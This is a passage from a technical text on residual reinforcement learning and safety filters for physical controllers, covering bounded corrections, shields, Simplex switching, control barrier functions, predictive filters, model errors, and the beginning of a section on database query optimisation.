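A limit on the correction also limits the damage that a badly trained network can do. Suppose a controller halves the error x at every step, and the correction e adds directly to the result:

xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + eₖ, with |eₖ| ≤ 0.2.

Then |xₖ₊₁| ≤ 0.5|xₖ| + 0.2, and applying this repeatedly brings the bound towards 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The error therefore settles within 0.4 whatever the network outputs. If the network always pushes at its limit in the same direction, the error approaches 0.4. Starting from zero, it reaches 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375 in the first four steps.

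If the machine has a hard limit of 0.3, the third step exceeds it. To guarantee that the machine stays within the limit, it must start there and the correction must be at most 0.15, because 0.15/0.5 = 0.3.

A tighter bound on the correction leaves less room to improve on the controller. Suppose a steady wind adds 0.3 to the error at each step, and the controller alone settles at an error of 0.6. A correction of up to 0.2 can reduce this to 0.2, while one of up to 0.15 can reduce it only to 0.3. Removing the error entirely requires a bound of 0.3, but with that bound a bad network could hold the error at 0.6 even without wind.

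The calculation also assumes that the loop keeps 50% of its error at each step. If the real loop keeps 80%, the same correction of 0.2 can push the error to 1.0. Deriving a bound on the state from a bound on the command requires a model of the loop, and errors in that model weaken the bound on the state.

### Why value learning is slow

Residual RL can still need a lot of data. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, note that even Policy Decorator, a leading method, requires more than a million interactions. They traced the slow learning to the critic, which here scores commands as well as states. The policy improves by following the critic's gradient, so the critic's errors directly affect the corrections.

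One problem, which Ma and colleagues call the cold start, is that the critic starts with random values, so its early estimates can ruin a base policy that already works. They fixed this by running the base policy alone for 20,000 transitions and giving the critic those records to learn from. Without the records, training failed entirely on the hardest task, inserting a peg with sub-millimetre precision. The critic's estimates first moved towards the rewards that the base policy collected, then diverged. With the records, the estimates stayed accurate.

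Adding noise while collecting the records, to cover more situations, made performance on the peg task collapse. Training the critic alone for a while before the policy also failed, even with four times as much data. This is because their algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward. A correction that starts near zero is almost deterministic, so the bonus becomes a penalty roughly ten times larger than the task reward, and the critic learns the penalty. The 2021 robot-challenge team did find it useful to train its value function alone, for a million steps. That team used PPO, whose value estimate normally contains no such bonus, which probably explains the different result.

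The other cause is a mismatch in scale between the base command and the correction. The critic receives their sum, and with λ at 0.1 the correction barely changes it, so the critic has trouble telling good corrections from bad ones. Ma and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic to a standard mean and spread. This roughly doubled the critic's sensitivity to the correction. Without normalisation, the peg task failed almost completely at every λ from 0.05 to 0.4. Normalising the policy network did not help, which is consistent with the problem lying in the critic's input.

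Ma and colleagues combined both changes in a method called DAWN and tested it on simulated tasks that included turning unfamiliar taps, pushing a chair with two arms and hammering a nail with a 24-joint hand. The base policies were two kinds of imitation-trained network, one on eight tasks and the other on four. They compared DAWN with Policy Decorator and plain residual RL, using eight random seeds. On average over six tasks, DAWN converged about five times faster than earlier methods, and on the peg task it reached 90% success about six times faster than Policy Decorator.

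The 20,000 transitions cover only the preparation. Training on the peg task still took hundreds of thousands of steps, which is more practical in a simulator than in a factory. None of the bases was a classical controller, but both causes should also be present with one, because the critic would still start at random and the base command would still dominate the sum.

### Calibrating a diesel engine

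A car engine's control unit looks up targets in maps, which are tables of numbers that engineers calibrate by hand. Neural networks could replace the maps, but engineers find the networks hard to explain and so hard to put into production cars. In *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues took a map as the base controller, used a learned correction to improve it, and then removed the network.

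Their map gives the target mass of air per stroke for each engine speed and fuel quantity. Too little air causes soot, and too much raises nitrogen oxides (NOx). The team connected a real control unit to a simulated two-litre diesel engine. A small computer beside the unit ran the policy and wrote its correction into the unit, which added it to the target. The reward penalised NOx, soot and errors in the turbocharger's boost pressure.

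After each round of training, the team evaluated the best policy at every grid point of the map, permanently added its corrections, and started the next round from the new map. This avoids the trade-off in the scalar example, because each correction stays small while the total change can grow. Over the rounds, the air target in the part-load region fell to 60% of its starting value. The small bound limits how far each round can move from the previous map but doesn't limit the total change from the original, so someone still has to check the final table.

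Five rounds took 295 hours of simulated driving and 116 hours of training, 411 hours in total. The best policy earned a reward of −570.6, compared with −574.9 for the manufacturer's production calibration, a difference of less than 1%. With the policy, the engine emitted less NOx over the cycle but more soot, and its brief NOx peaks were higher. The table made from the policy loses a little precision between grid points. Kampmeier and colleagues conclude that their calibration can compete with the manufacturer's but does not necessarily beat it.

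This is a strong result for automation, since training began from a deliberately poor map. It is weaker evidence for other driving conditions, because training used a single seven-minute segment of a standard driving cycle, mostly at low and medium load. The map hardly changed in regions that the engine rarely visited. In the last two rounds the reward began to fluctuate, which the team attributes to a local minimum, a known risk when every correction is small. Engineers still had to choose the weights on NOx, soot and boost pressure.

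### A base controller that is wrong in kind

A bounded correction can repair a controller that is slightly off, but not always one with the wrong structure. If the factor in the scalar example is 1.1 instead of 0.5, the base controller lets the error grow by 10% per step. A correction of up to 0.2 can hold the error while the error is below 2, because growth then adds less than 0.2 per step. Above 2, the error grows whatever the network does. A larger bound raises this threshold but does not remove it, so the error is no longer guaranteed to settle.

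A failure can also be caused by an earlier phase of the task. *Improving Imitation Policies for Multi-Phase Tasks through Residual Learning Allocation* (2026) gives the example of a point mass that must pass through a channel and then dock slowly. The base policy lets the mass leave the channel too fast for braking in the dock to bring it below the speed limit, so a correction trained only at the dock, where the failure appears, cannot succeed. Replacing the base policy with a simple feedback controller only in the channel is enough to complete the task.

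Some tasks need an action that the base controller lacks, and small corrections to its commands cannot supply it. In *Hybrid Residual Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Book Insertion* (2026), the learned policy corrects the command that pushes a book onto a shelf and also decides when the gripper releases the book.

The quality of the base policy matters even when its type is suitable. *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025) compared two versions of the same base policy on a lamp-assembly task, one trained for 100 steps and one for 3,000. Corrections added to the better base learned faster and reached higher final performance. Within the training time allowed, the correction did not make up for the weaker base.

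### Corrections that work against the loop

The base controller cannot distinguish a learned correction from a disturbance, so it may counteract the correction. A controller that accumulates past errors will gradually cancel any steady correction that moves the machine away from its target, and the effort of both is wasted.

A correction can stay within its bound and still undo the controller's stability. In the original scalar example, suppose the network outputs 0.6x, up to its limit of 0.2. Near the target, the loop's factor becomes 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so an error of 0.01 grows by 10% per step until the correction reaches its limit, and the error settles near 0.4. The bound still holds, but the machine no longer returns to its target.

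*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) guards against such conflicts by limiting the size of the correction by design, suppressing any correction that opposes the base command, and letting the correction's gain decay to zero unless performance has dropped for some time. The base controller was a frozen RL policy for simulated walking and running. Under moderate faults, such as weakened motors, the corrections raised the score by about 66% for a running robot and 53% for a humanoid.

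When the base controller is too forceful, for example after a change that makes the machine lighter, the right correction reduces the command, but the rule against opposing corrections blocks it.

Other methods restrict where the correction acts. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, at first apply it only where the base policy is uncertain, measured for instance by distance from its training data. On three simulated tasks with one type of base policy, standard residual RL improved on the base in only one. Their version beat every alternative in all three, although its success rate dipped early in training. Such a dip matters on a real machine, where failures can damage hardware. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses human interventions to learn when a correction is needed and in which directions,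 and uses RL to learn its size.

### A shield that overrides the policy

A designer who wants more than a bound can add a shield, a safety filter that changes any command that would threaten stability. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, combined a shield with residual RL on simulated robot arms. The learned policy could add up to 10 newton-metres of torque per joint to the output of a classical adaptive controller. RL without the classical controller diverged within 10 training episodes.

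Their shield relies on a Lyapunov function V, a measure of distance from the target that must keep falling. They learned V from data, and required it to fall at a rate of at least αV. For a proposed torque τ, this condition takes the form b·τ ≤ c, where b describes how strongly each joint's torque affects V. The shield applies the closest torque that satisfies it:

τ − b · max(0, b·τ − c) / ‖b‖².

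The team trained on a two-joint arm with loads from 0 to 1.5 kilograms. The table shows the typical tracking error in radians under normal friction.

| Load | Classical controller | Hybrid with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0.500 | 22.1 |
| 0.2 kg | 0.418 | 3.60 |
| 0.4 kg | 0.416 | 0.194 |
| 0.6 kg | 0.459 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 kg | 0.575 | 0.723 |
| 1.5 kg | 0.689 | 0.879 |

The hybrid halved the error at 0.4 kilograms but did worse at every other load listed, even though training covered the whole range. The failure with an empty gripper comes partly from the shield's formula, which divides by b, and b is close to zero where torque hardly affects V. For a single joint with b = 0.01 and an excess of 0.1, the shield changes the torque by 10 units. Switching the shield off at small b reduced the instability but did not remove it, so the policy probably contributed as well.

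Besides preventing harm, the shield could also reduce the error. In a separate test at 0.4 kilograms, the correction without a shield lowered the error by only 5%, and a shield based on the textbook V added nothing. A shield based on the learned V brought the reduction to 41%. When a safety margin for model errors was added to that shield, the error was 6% higher than with no correction.

On a simulated arm with seven joints, the shield changed the policy's command at about 70% of steps in training runs resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Cirrincione and Fagiolini tried nine variations, mostly changes to the reward, but the rate stayed about the same. They explain that the learned V adapts to the policy that produced its training data, so the shield blocks departures from that policy's behaviour. These runs tracked 10 to 15% worse than the classical controller alone. In a run started from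 scratch, the shield was active at 36% of steps and the tracking error was within 2% of the classical controller's. The classical controller had an exact model of the arm, so there was little left to correct.

There is little evidence that more joints cause more overrides. A two-joint arm without load or friction had an override rate of about 9%, but the setups differed in more than the number of joints. A companion paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026), attributes the 70% rate to training the policy and the shield as adversaries. More joints do weaken the guarantee, however. The proof that V keeps falling needs a bound on the model's error and a state that stays inside a known region. The team's method for checking V from samples gives no useful bound above ten state variables, and the seven-joint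 arm has 35.

The companion paper instead has the policy set the classical controller's gains, much as a network can set the weights of a predictive controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that the shield never has to act if training reaches the optimum of its constrained problem. They tested the design only on a two-joint arm. Where the effects of friction lasted longest, four of ten training runs either diverged or ended in a policy that ignored the load.

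## Checks between a learned policy and the machine

The shield on the simulated robot arms checked a learned correction to a classical controller. Engineers can place the same kind of safety filter after a policy that does the whole job. The policy can then be a network that nobody can verify, as long as the filter is sound. But the filter relies on a model of the machine, which may be wrong, and the filter's interventions lead the policy into situations it would not have reached alone.

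### A set the machine can always stay inside

A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared, needs v²/(2b) = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is still travelling at that speed with 24 metres left, braking can no longer prevent a crash, so a filter that only checks for contact intervenes too late.

The filter instead needs a controlled-invariant set, in which every state has an action that always keeps the system in the set. For the car, this set contains every distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/16. A car inside it can brake at 8 metres per second squared and remain inside until it stops, and a stopped car can stay where it is. If braking is the only option, this is the largest such set, because every car outside it crashes. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety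 Filtering*, count an action as safe only if every next state it could lead to lies in the largest controlled-invariant set.

A single formula describes the car's set, but the sets for most machines are harder to calculate. Oh and colleagues note that the exact numerical method does not scale beyond about six state variables, and a walking robot has dozens. Engineers therefore either use a smaller set that they can calculate, which makes the filter more cautious than necessary, or train a network to approximate the largest set, which loses the guarantee.

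### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, runs two controllers side by side. One performs well but is too complex to verify, and the other is simple and trusted. A small piece of decision logic keeps the complex controller in control as long as the trusted one could still recover from the next state, and otherwise switches to the trusted one.

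In the car, the learned policy is the complex controller and full braking is the trusted one. Suppose the policy proposes to hold 20 metres per second, and the car needs 25 metres to stop from that speed. The logic runs every 0.1 seconds, so the car moves 2 metres between checks. With 27.5 metres left, holding speed would leave 25.5, so the logic allows it. At the next check, holding speed would leave only 23.5, so the logic brakes instead and the car stops with half a metre to spare. If the brakes took half a second to respond, the car would need another 10 metres to stop.

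The logic needs only one prediction per step, but the trusted controller does not take the task into account, so the car stops in its lane even where it could have driven around the obstacle.

### Blocking actions with a logical rule

Shielding suits systems with a finite number of states and actions. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "never" and "until". *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 method that turns the rule into an automaton, a state machine that tracks whether the rule still holds. An algorithm then finds every action after which a violation could become unavoidable. During operation, the policy ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If none of them is safe, the shield picks a safe action at random from the remaining ones.

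If a warehouse robot must never share an aisle with a forklift, the shield keeps it out of an empty aisle when a forklift could enter before the robot gets out. A logical rule can also cover the order of events, which is hard to express as a distance. For example, it can require that after an alarm the robot return to its dock before it moves another box.

Shielding works only for small problems, because the work of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states. To shield a machine with continuous states, the designer must divide those states into cells, and the guarantee holds only if the divided model covers everything the real machine can do.

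### Choosing the nearest allowed action

A control barrier function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command u only if

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Closer to the edge it must fall more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the model is exact, a machine that starts inside the set therefore never leaves it.

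For many machines the dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, so dh/dt depends linearly on the command. The filter can then find the allowed command closest to the policy's command, u_policy, by solving a small quadratic program:

minimise ½‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

When there is only one condition, this is the same projection that the shield used on the robot arms. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to keep a robot arm away from obstacles, with h measuring the separation between an ellipsoid around the gripper and another around the obstacle.

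For the car, let h = d − v²/16 and let u be the deceleration. Then dh/dt = −v + vu/8. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes u ≥ 8(1 − h/v). At 20 metres per second, the filter requires no braking at 45 metres, a deceleration of at least 4 at 35 metres, 6 at 30 metres and the full 8 at 25 metres. At 30 metres, it raises a proposed deceleration of 2 to 6 but leaves a proposed 7 unchanged. The car brakes progressively instead of switching to full braking at the last moment.

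Finding h is the difficult part. The obvious choice for the car, h = d, does not work because the distance changes at the rate −v, which does not contain the braking command. The filter's condition would then place no constraint on how hard the car brakes.

The nearest allowed action is also not always the best one. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAITH* that the projection minimises the change to the present command and ignores how that change affects the rest of the task. For example, steering slightly left may be the nearest allowed action but lead into a dead end.

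### Planning an escape ahead

A predictive safety filter solves a problem similar to MPC at every step, but the objective is only to stay close to the policy's command. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, state it for a linear system. If û is the policy's command, x₀ the current state and N the horizon, the filter minimises

‖û − u₀‖²

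subject to the model xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, limits on every state and command, and the requirement that the last state x_N lies in a terminal safe set. The machine executes u₀, and the remaining commands are an escape plan that the filter keeps in reserve. If the problem has no solution at the next step, the filter follows the rest of the stored plan into the terminal set. This is the recursive feasibility argument from MPC, applied to safety instead of cost.

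The filter accepts any state from which it can find a path into the terminal set within the horizon. The terminal set can therefore be as small as "standing still", and nobody has to calculate the largest safe set in advance.

Yin and colleagues shorten the computation at each step by learning the coefficients of the quadratic program and running only about ten solver iterations. Because the filter is still a quadratic program, they can check it after training with a second optimisation problem, which searches all safe states and policy commands for a case where the next state leaves the safe set. If the search proves that no such case exists, the filter is safe. Training needs no model of the machine, but this check does, because A and B appear in the second problem. The check also assumes linear dynamics and a solver that runs until it converges, whereas the filter's solver stops after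 about ten iterations.

Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, put a predictive filter on a four-legged robot that walks among clutter it must not touch. The filter works on the planned footholds, which a frozen walking policy turns into joint movements:

1. It simulates the planned footholds with a full physics model for the next five steps.
2. If it predicts no collision, it passes the next foothold to the policy unchanged.
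3. Otherwise it samples 512 alternative sequences, simulates each, and improves them over three rounds.
4. It passes on the first foothold of the improved sequence, then repeats.

The filter plans three times a second while the walking policy runs 50 times a second, so a slow search leaves the robot with an old plan but does not make it fall. In simulation, the robot was in contact with obstacles for about 30 time steps per episode, fewer than without a filter or with either of two filters based on a simplified model of the robot. Some contact remained because the filter treats collisions as penalties, not hard constraints. The filter also needs to know the position and shape of every obstacle in advance.

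### A wrong stopping distance

All four kinds of filter use a model, and an error in the model can defeat them even when the logic is correct. Suppose the switching filter assumes that the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the road is wet and allows only 4. The filter lets the car approach at 20 metres per second until 25 metres remain, then brakes as hard as it can. At the obstacle,

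v² = 20² − 2 × 4 × 25 = 200,

so the car hits it at about 14 metres per second, with half of its kinetic energy left. On this road it needed 50 metres.

The barrier function starts braking earlier but does not prevent the crash. It requires no braking until 45 metres remain, and even with full braking from that point, the car would hit the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. Measuring the real deceleration does not help either, because the car can measure it only once it is braking, and by then it is too close to stop.

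A designer who assumes braking of 4 metres per second squared protects the car on both roads but slows it on the dry one. With 30 metres of clear road, the cautious filter limits the car to 15.5 metres per second, while the less cautious one would allow 21.9.

Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be conformant, meaning that its predictions cover everything the real machine can do, allowing for disturbances and modelling errors. A conformant model can be much simpler than the machine, as long as it predicts too many possible behaviours rather than too few. They conclude that provable safety is not achievable without such a model.

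### Masking, replacement and projection

How a filter handles unsafe actions affects how well the policy learns. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods. Masking lets the policy choose only among safe actions. Replacement lets the policy propose any action and swaps an unsafe one for a safe one, chosen either at random or by a failsafe controller, as in Simplex. Projection swaps an unsafe action for the nearest safe one, as the barrier function does.

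The comparison used an inverted pendulum and a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with the same safe set throughout. Five RL algorithms were trained with ten random seeds each. None of the filtered policies left the safe set, while the unfiltered ones still broke the constraints after training converged.

Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required far fewer interventions than projection or masking. One probable reason is that random replacement spreads exploration over the whole safe set, whereas projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge, so the policy tries the edge far too often and the interior too rarely. Masking had to approximate the safe actions by a box centred on the middle of the full action range, which excluded many safe actions.

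When Krasowski and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the filter intervened, both replacement and projection improved, and on average they beat the unfiltered algorithms. The two test systems have only two and six state variables, and converting the safe set into the form the check needs takes too much computation for larger systems. Krasowski and colleagues also cite a comparison from energy systems in which a failsafe controller did better than random replacement, so the ranking may depend on the task.

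### What a perfect filter costs

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not reduce performance, although engineers have often assumed that any filter must, because it restricts what the policy can do. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. The second condition makes it the least restrictive filter possible.

The theorem has three parts:

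- A policy that trains behind the filter never leaves the safe set, whatever the RL algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one.
- If a policy comes within ε of the best possible long-run reward behind the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

The third part holds because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so a safe policy earns the same reward with it as without it, and because any policy combined with the filter takes only safe actions, so the combination is itself a safe policy. The best reward achievable with the filter therefore equals the best reward among safe policies.

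The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists, that training starts inside the largest safe set, that this set is not empty, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. These conditions exclude some common situations. If gusts can be arbitrarily strong, no state is certain to be safe, so the set is empty. A cautious filter is not perfect, so the theorem does not cover the car that assumes a wet road on a dry day. The theorem also does not cover how long training takes, and it compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, not with a faster one that takes risks.

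Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated RL tasks with constraints. A small car either drove to a goal between four pillars or followed a circle as fast as possible without touching the surrounding walls. The car provides more than 40 measurements, too many to compute an exact safe set, so the team trained a network to estimate how safe each state is and a fallback policy to steer away from danger. They used these to build two filters. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car reaches a known safe state, such as standing still.

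Over five random seeds, there were no violations during training with the rollout-based filter, and some with the value-based filter, though fewer than with two RL methods that had no filter. Both filtered policies performed as well as the unfiltered ones, and the rollout-based filter led to a clearly higher reward on the circle task.

These filters are learned approximations, and nobody has proved that either meets the theorem's definition of perfect. The value-based filter has no formal guarantee. Oh and colleagues call the rollout-based one valid because a poor fallback policy only makes it reject more actions. This holds only if the simulator matches the machine, which was easy to arrange in these experiments because the machine was itself simulated. The experiments are good evidence that a filter need not harm learning, but they do not show that the guarantee carries over to hardware.

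### When no safe action exists

A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 20 metres away is already outside its safe set. The barrier condition requires a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, but the brakes can deliver only 8, so the problem of finding the nearest safe action has no solution. The solver returns an error, and the designer has to decide what the car does next. Full braking would reduce the impact speed to about 9 metres per second, while repeating the previous command might not reduce it at all.

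Machines reach such states when someone pushes them or another vehicle pulls out. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the requirement so that a collision others make inevitable does not count as a violation.

FAITH, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, handles both cases with one learned filter. A network estimates the peak harm that will follow a given action if the robot does its best afterwards. A second network changes the policy's action, and its training loss is

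‖a_exec − a_policy‖² + λ · max(0, Q + δ),

where a_exec is the executed action, Q the estimated harm, with positive values for a violation, and δ a margin. If a safe action exists, the network learns to choose one near the policy's. If none exists, the harm term is positive for every action, and with a large λ the network learns to choose the least harmful.

The tests used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. The robot walked in one task and was pushed at the start of the other. The tests compared this approach with the same kind of robot without a filter and with a hand-written barrier function based on a simplified model of the robot's movement. The table gives the share of 4,096 runs without a violation and the average reward.

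| Controller | Walking | Pushed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37%, 2,428 | 21.53%, 123 |
| Barrier function, most cautious setting | 99.95%, 2,094 | 84.52%, 116 |
| Barrier function, looser setting | 99.71%, 2,362 | 78.56%, 117 |
| Learned filter (FAITH) | 99.95%, 2,365 | 85.45%, 80 |

Both kinds of filter are much safer than none, but the case for the learned filter over the classical one is weaker. When the robot was walking, the looser barrier function earned the same reward as the learned filter and was safe in all but 0.3% of runs. When the robot was pushed, the learned filter was less than one percentage point safer than the cautious barrier function and earned about 30% less reward, because the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area, which the task counts as safe.

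Safety depends heavily on the weight λ. In a small test problem, training with the maximum λ set to a quarter of its usual value reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues say that their filter has no formal guarantee, and their trials on a real robot were demonstrations without statistics.

### Repeated overrides

A policy that does not account for the filter may repeatedly propose the same unsafe action. Suppose the policy accelerates to close the gap to a truck. The filter brakes at the edge of the safe set, the gap opens, and the policy accelerates again. Engineers call this chattering. The car breaks no constraint, but it wastes energy and makes little progress.

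*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each tried to reach the opponent's line first, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In an asymmetric version, one robot attacked and the other defended. The team trained its own policies with a learned filter in place. It trained four other safe RL methods without the filter, then tested each with and without it.

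In the asymmetric game, the policies trained behind the filter won 77.5% of their matches. The best of the other methods, which ended each training run at the first violation, won 68.1% without the filter. Adding the filter only at deployment lowered its win rate to 46.0% and left its share of violation-free games at about 69%. Three of the four methods won less often with the filter. In the symmetric game, adding the filter raised the share of violation-free games by up to 22.4 percentage points but hardly changed the win rates. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter constantly interrupted them.

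Zhang and colleagues found the same on a driving task from the Safety Gym family. When they trained the policy without the filter and added it afterwards, the average reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0. Training with the filter in place removes most of the conflict, as the theorem predicts, because the policy's training includes the results of each override. The policy learns to avoid overrides without needing a description of the filter.

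Wu and colleagues also extended the theorem to two-player games. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If both players use perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe strategies. Their learned filter was not perfect, and even their own policies broke a rule in 10 to 12% of simulated games. Against a human opponent on a real field, the robot stayed safe in eight of ten attacks and nine of ten defences. It did better than the other methods on attack, but ten trials are too few to tell us much about rare failures.

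### Behaviour outside the training data

Policies that imitate demonstrations cannot adapt to the filter in this way, because their training recordings contain no interventions. Such a policy can end up in a situation unlike any in its training when a filter pushes it off its usual path, and it has not learned how to finish the task from there.

Huang and colleagues tested a barrier-function filter on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket with an obstacle in the way. The policy, a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction, had learned from 200 demonstrations in which nothing blocked the path. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 20 trials and still completed the task in 30% of them. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle but completed the task in only 5% of trials.

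The team then replaced 150 of the demonstrations with others that reached the basket along curved or offset paths, with no obstacle present. The filtered policy succeeded in 65% of trials, and in 75% when the new demonstrations showed ways around an obstacle. The amount of data was the same, so the gain came from its variety. The filter was still needed, because without it the two policies avoided collisions in only 80% and 65% of trials, and less often with unfamiliar obstacles.

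Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, changed the filter instead of the data. Their filter keeps the robot on its intended path and only slows it down or stops it. The policy proposes a sequence of positions, which the filter turns into a smooth trajectory. The filter then checks, up to a thousand times a second, whether the robot could take the next short step and still stop before reaching any place the person's hand might be. If not, the robot follows the last stopping motion that passed the check. The check assumes limits on how fast the person can move and how large the measurement errors can be.

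The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still resemble its training data when the robot moves slowly. In a task where the robot sorted blocks next to a person, it succeeded in 80% of trials with this filter and in 43% with a barrier function. Across all the team's real tasks, the unfiltered policies violated the safety limits 56% of the time and the filtered ones never did, while the success rate stayed at about 80%. The method suits moving obstacles, but if a box stays in the robot's path, the robot stops and does not finish the task. Huang and colleagues address this situation with varied demonstrations.

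### A learned model that detects danger too late

Nobody can write down the dynamics of many robot tasks, such as handling soft or fragile objects. Some researchers therefore build the filter on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how this list will change. A second network learns from these predictions which states lead to failure. Errors in the world model carry over to the safety estimate.

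*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that learned on normal ground and then entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. This is the wet-road problem with a learned model. The filter underestimated how far the car would travel per step, so it intervened too late to avoid an obstacle. In a second test, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, and a standard filter of this kind stepped in only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

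A common safeguard is to train several world models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In the slippery zone the check gave no warning, because the models all made the same wrong prediction.

After each step, Cao and Bansal compare the state that the model predicted with the state that the new image implies, and calculate a radius from the recent prediction errors. The filter then evaluates the proposed action by the worst state within that radius of the prediction. The radius is small when the model is accurate, so the filter rarely intervenes, and the filter intervenes earlier as the errors grow. The error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

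On a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, the method prevented twice as many recorded failures, replayed with delayed camera images, as the best competing filter. Its theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, provided the calibration data resemble the deployment, but it does not guarantee safety. The method also reacts only after an error has appeared. It works in the slippery zone because the car enters it some distance before the obstacle. On the wet road, the first error appears when the car brakes, and by then there is no room left.

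### Cooling plants and cars

In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that neural networks could cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%, with human operators carrying out the recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controls the equipment directly. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use.

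The settings pass through two checks. The system in the cloud discards any that break the operators' safety limits or for which the networks' predictions are uncertain. The local control system at the data centre then checks the remaining settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators can leave the learned control mode at any time, which returns the plant to its conventional rules. This arrangement is close to the Simplex design, with the conventional rules as the trusted controller.

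The savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% as the system gathered data. Google kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for greater reliability. The account does not report how often the local system rejected a set-point, so it is better evidence about the energy savings than about the checks. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials of a related system at two commercial sites.

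A check must run faster in a car than in a cooling plant, where temperatures change slowly. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software as a dual stack. One stack uses an end-to-end AI model to turn sensor data into driving decisions, and the other is a separate perception and planning stack that NVIDIA says is certified for safety. The company offers the software for supervised driving and for cars that drive themselves under defined conditions. The first car to use it is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with supervised driving.

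NVIDIA's product description does not explain how the car chooses between the stacks when they disagree, so it is unclear whether the classical stack works as a switch, a filter or a second opinion. It also omits collision rates, the number of disagreements and any comparison with either stack alone. These numbers matter because a classical planner can veto a manoeuvre only if its own perception has detected the hazard, so a certified planner that misses a pedestrian would approve the same path as the learned model.

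## Learning that steers a running engine: database queries and network traffic

A safety filter has to check whether each action proposed by a learned policy is safe. Databases and network protocols need much less of this checking, because the engine underneath produces valid output whatever the learned component chooses. A bad choice of procedure slows a database query, but any valid procedure returns the same rows. A badly chosen sending rate delays a file but does not corrupt it, because a protocol that guarantees delivery resends lost packets.

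The slowdown can still be severe. A query that should take a second may run for hours, or use up the machine's memory and return no answer. In a network, some of the delay also affects other people's traffic.

### How a database chooses a plan

A query in SQL, the standard database language, describes the wanted result but not how to compute it. The database's query optimiser chooses a plan, which sets the order for joining the tables, the method for each join and the way to read each table. To do this, it rewrites the query in a standard form, generates alternative plans, estimates the computing resources each would need and selects the plan with the lowest estimate to run. Tian (2025) notes in *Query Optimization in the Wild*, an account of industrial practice from Microsoft, that this core design has remained stable for nearly half a century.

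The number of alternatives grows quickly with the number of tables. Ten tables can be joined one after another in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million. PostgreSQL, the open-source database used in most of the tests below, by default searches systematically when a query joins fewer than 12 tables and uses a randomised search for 12 or more.

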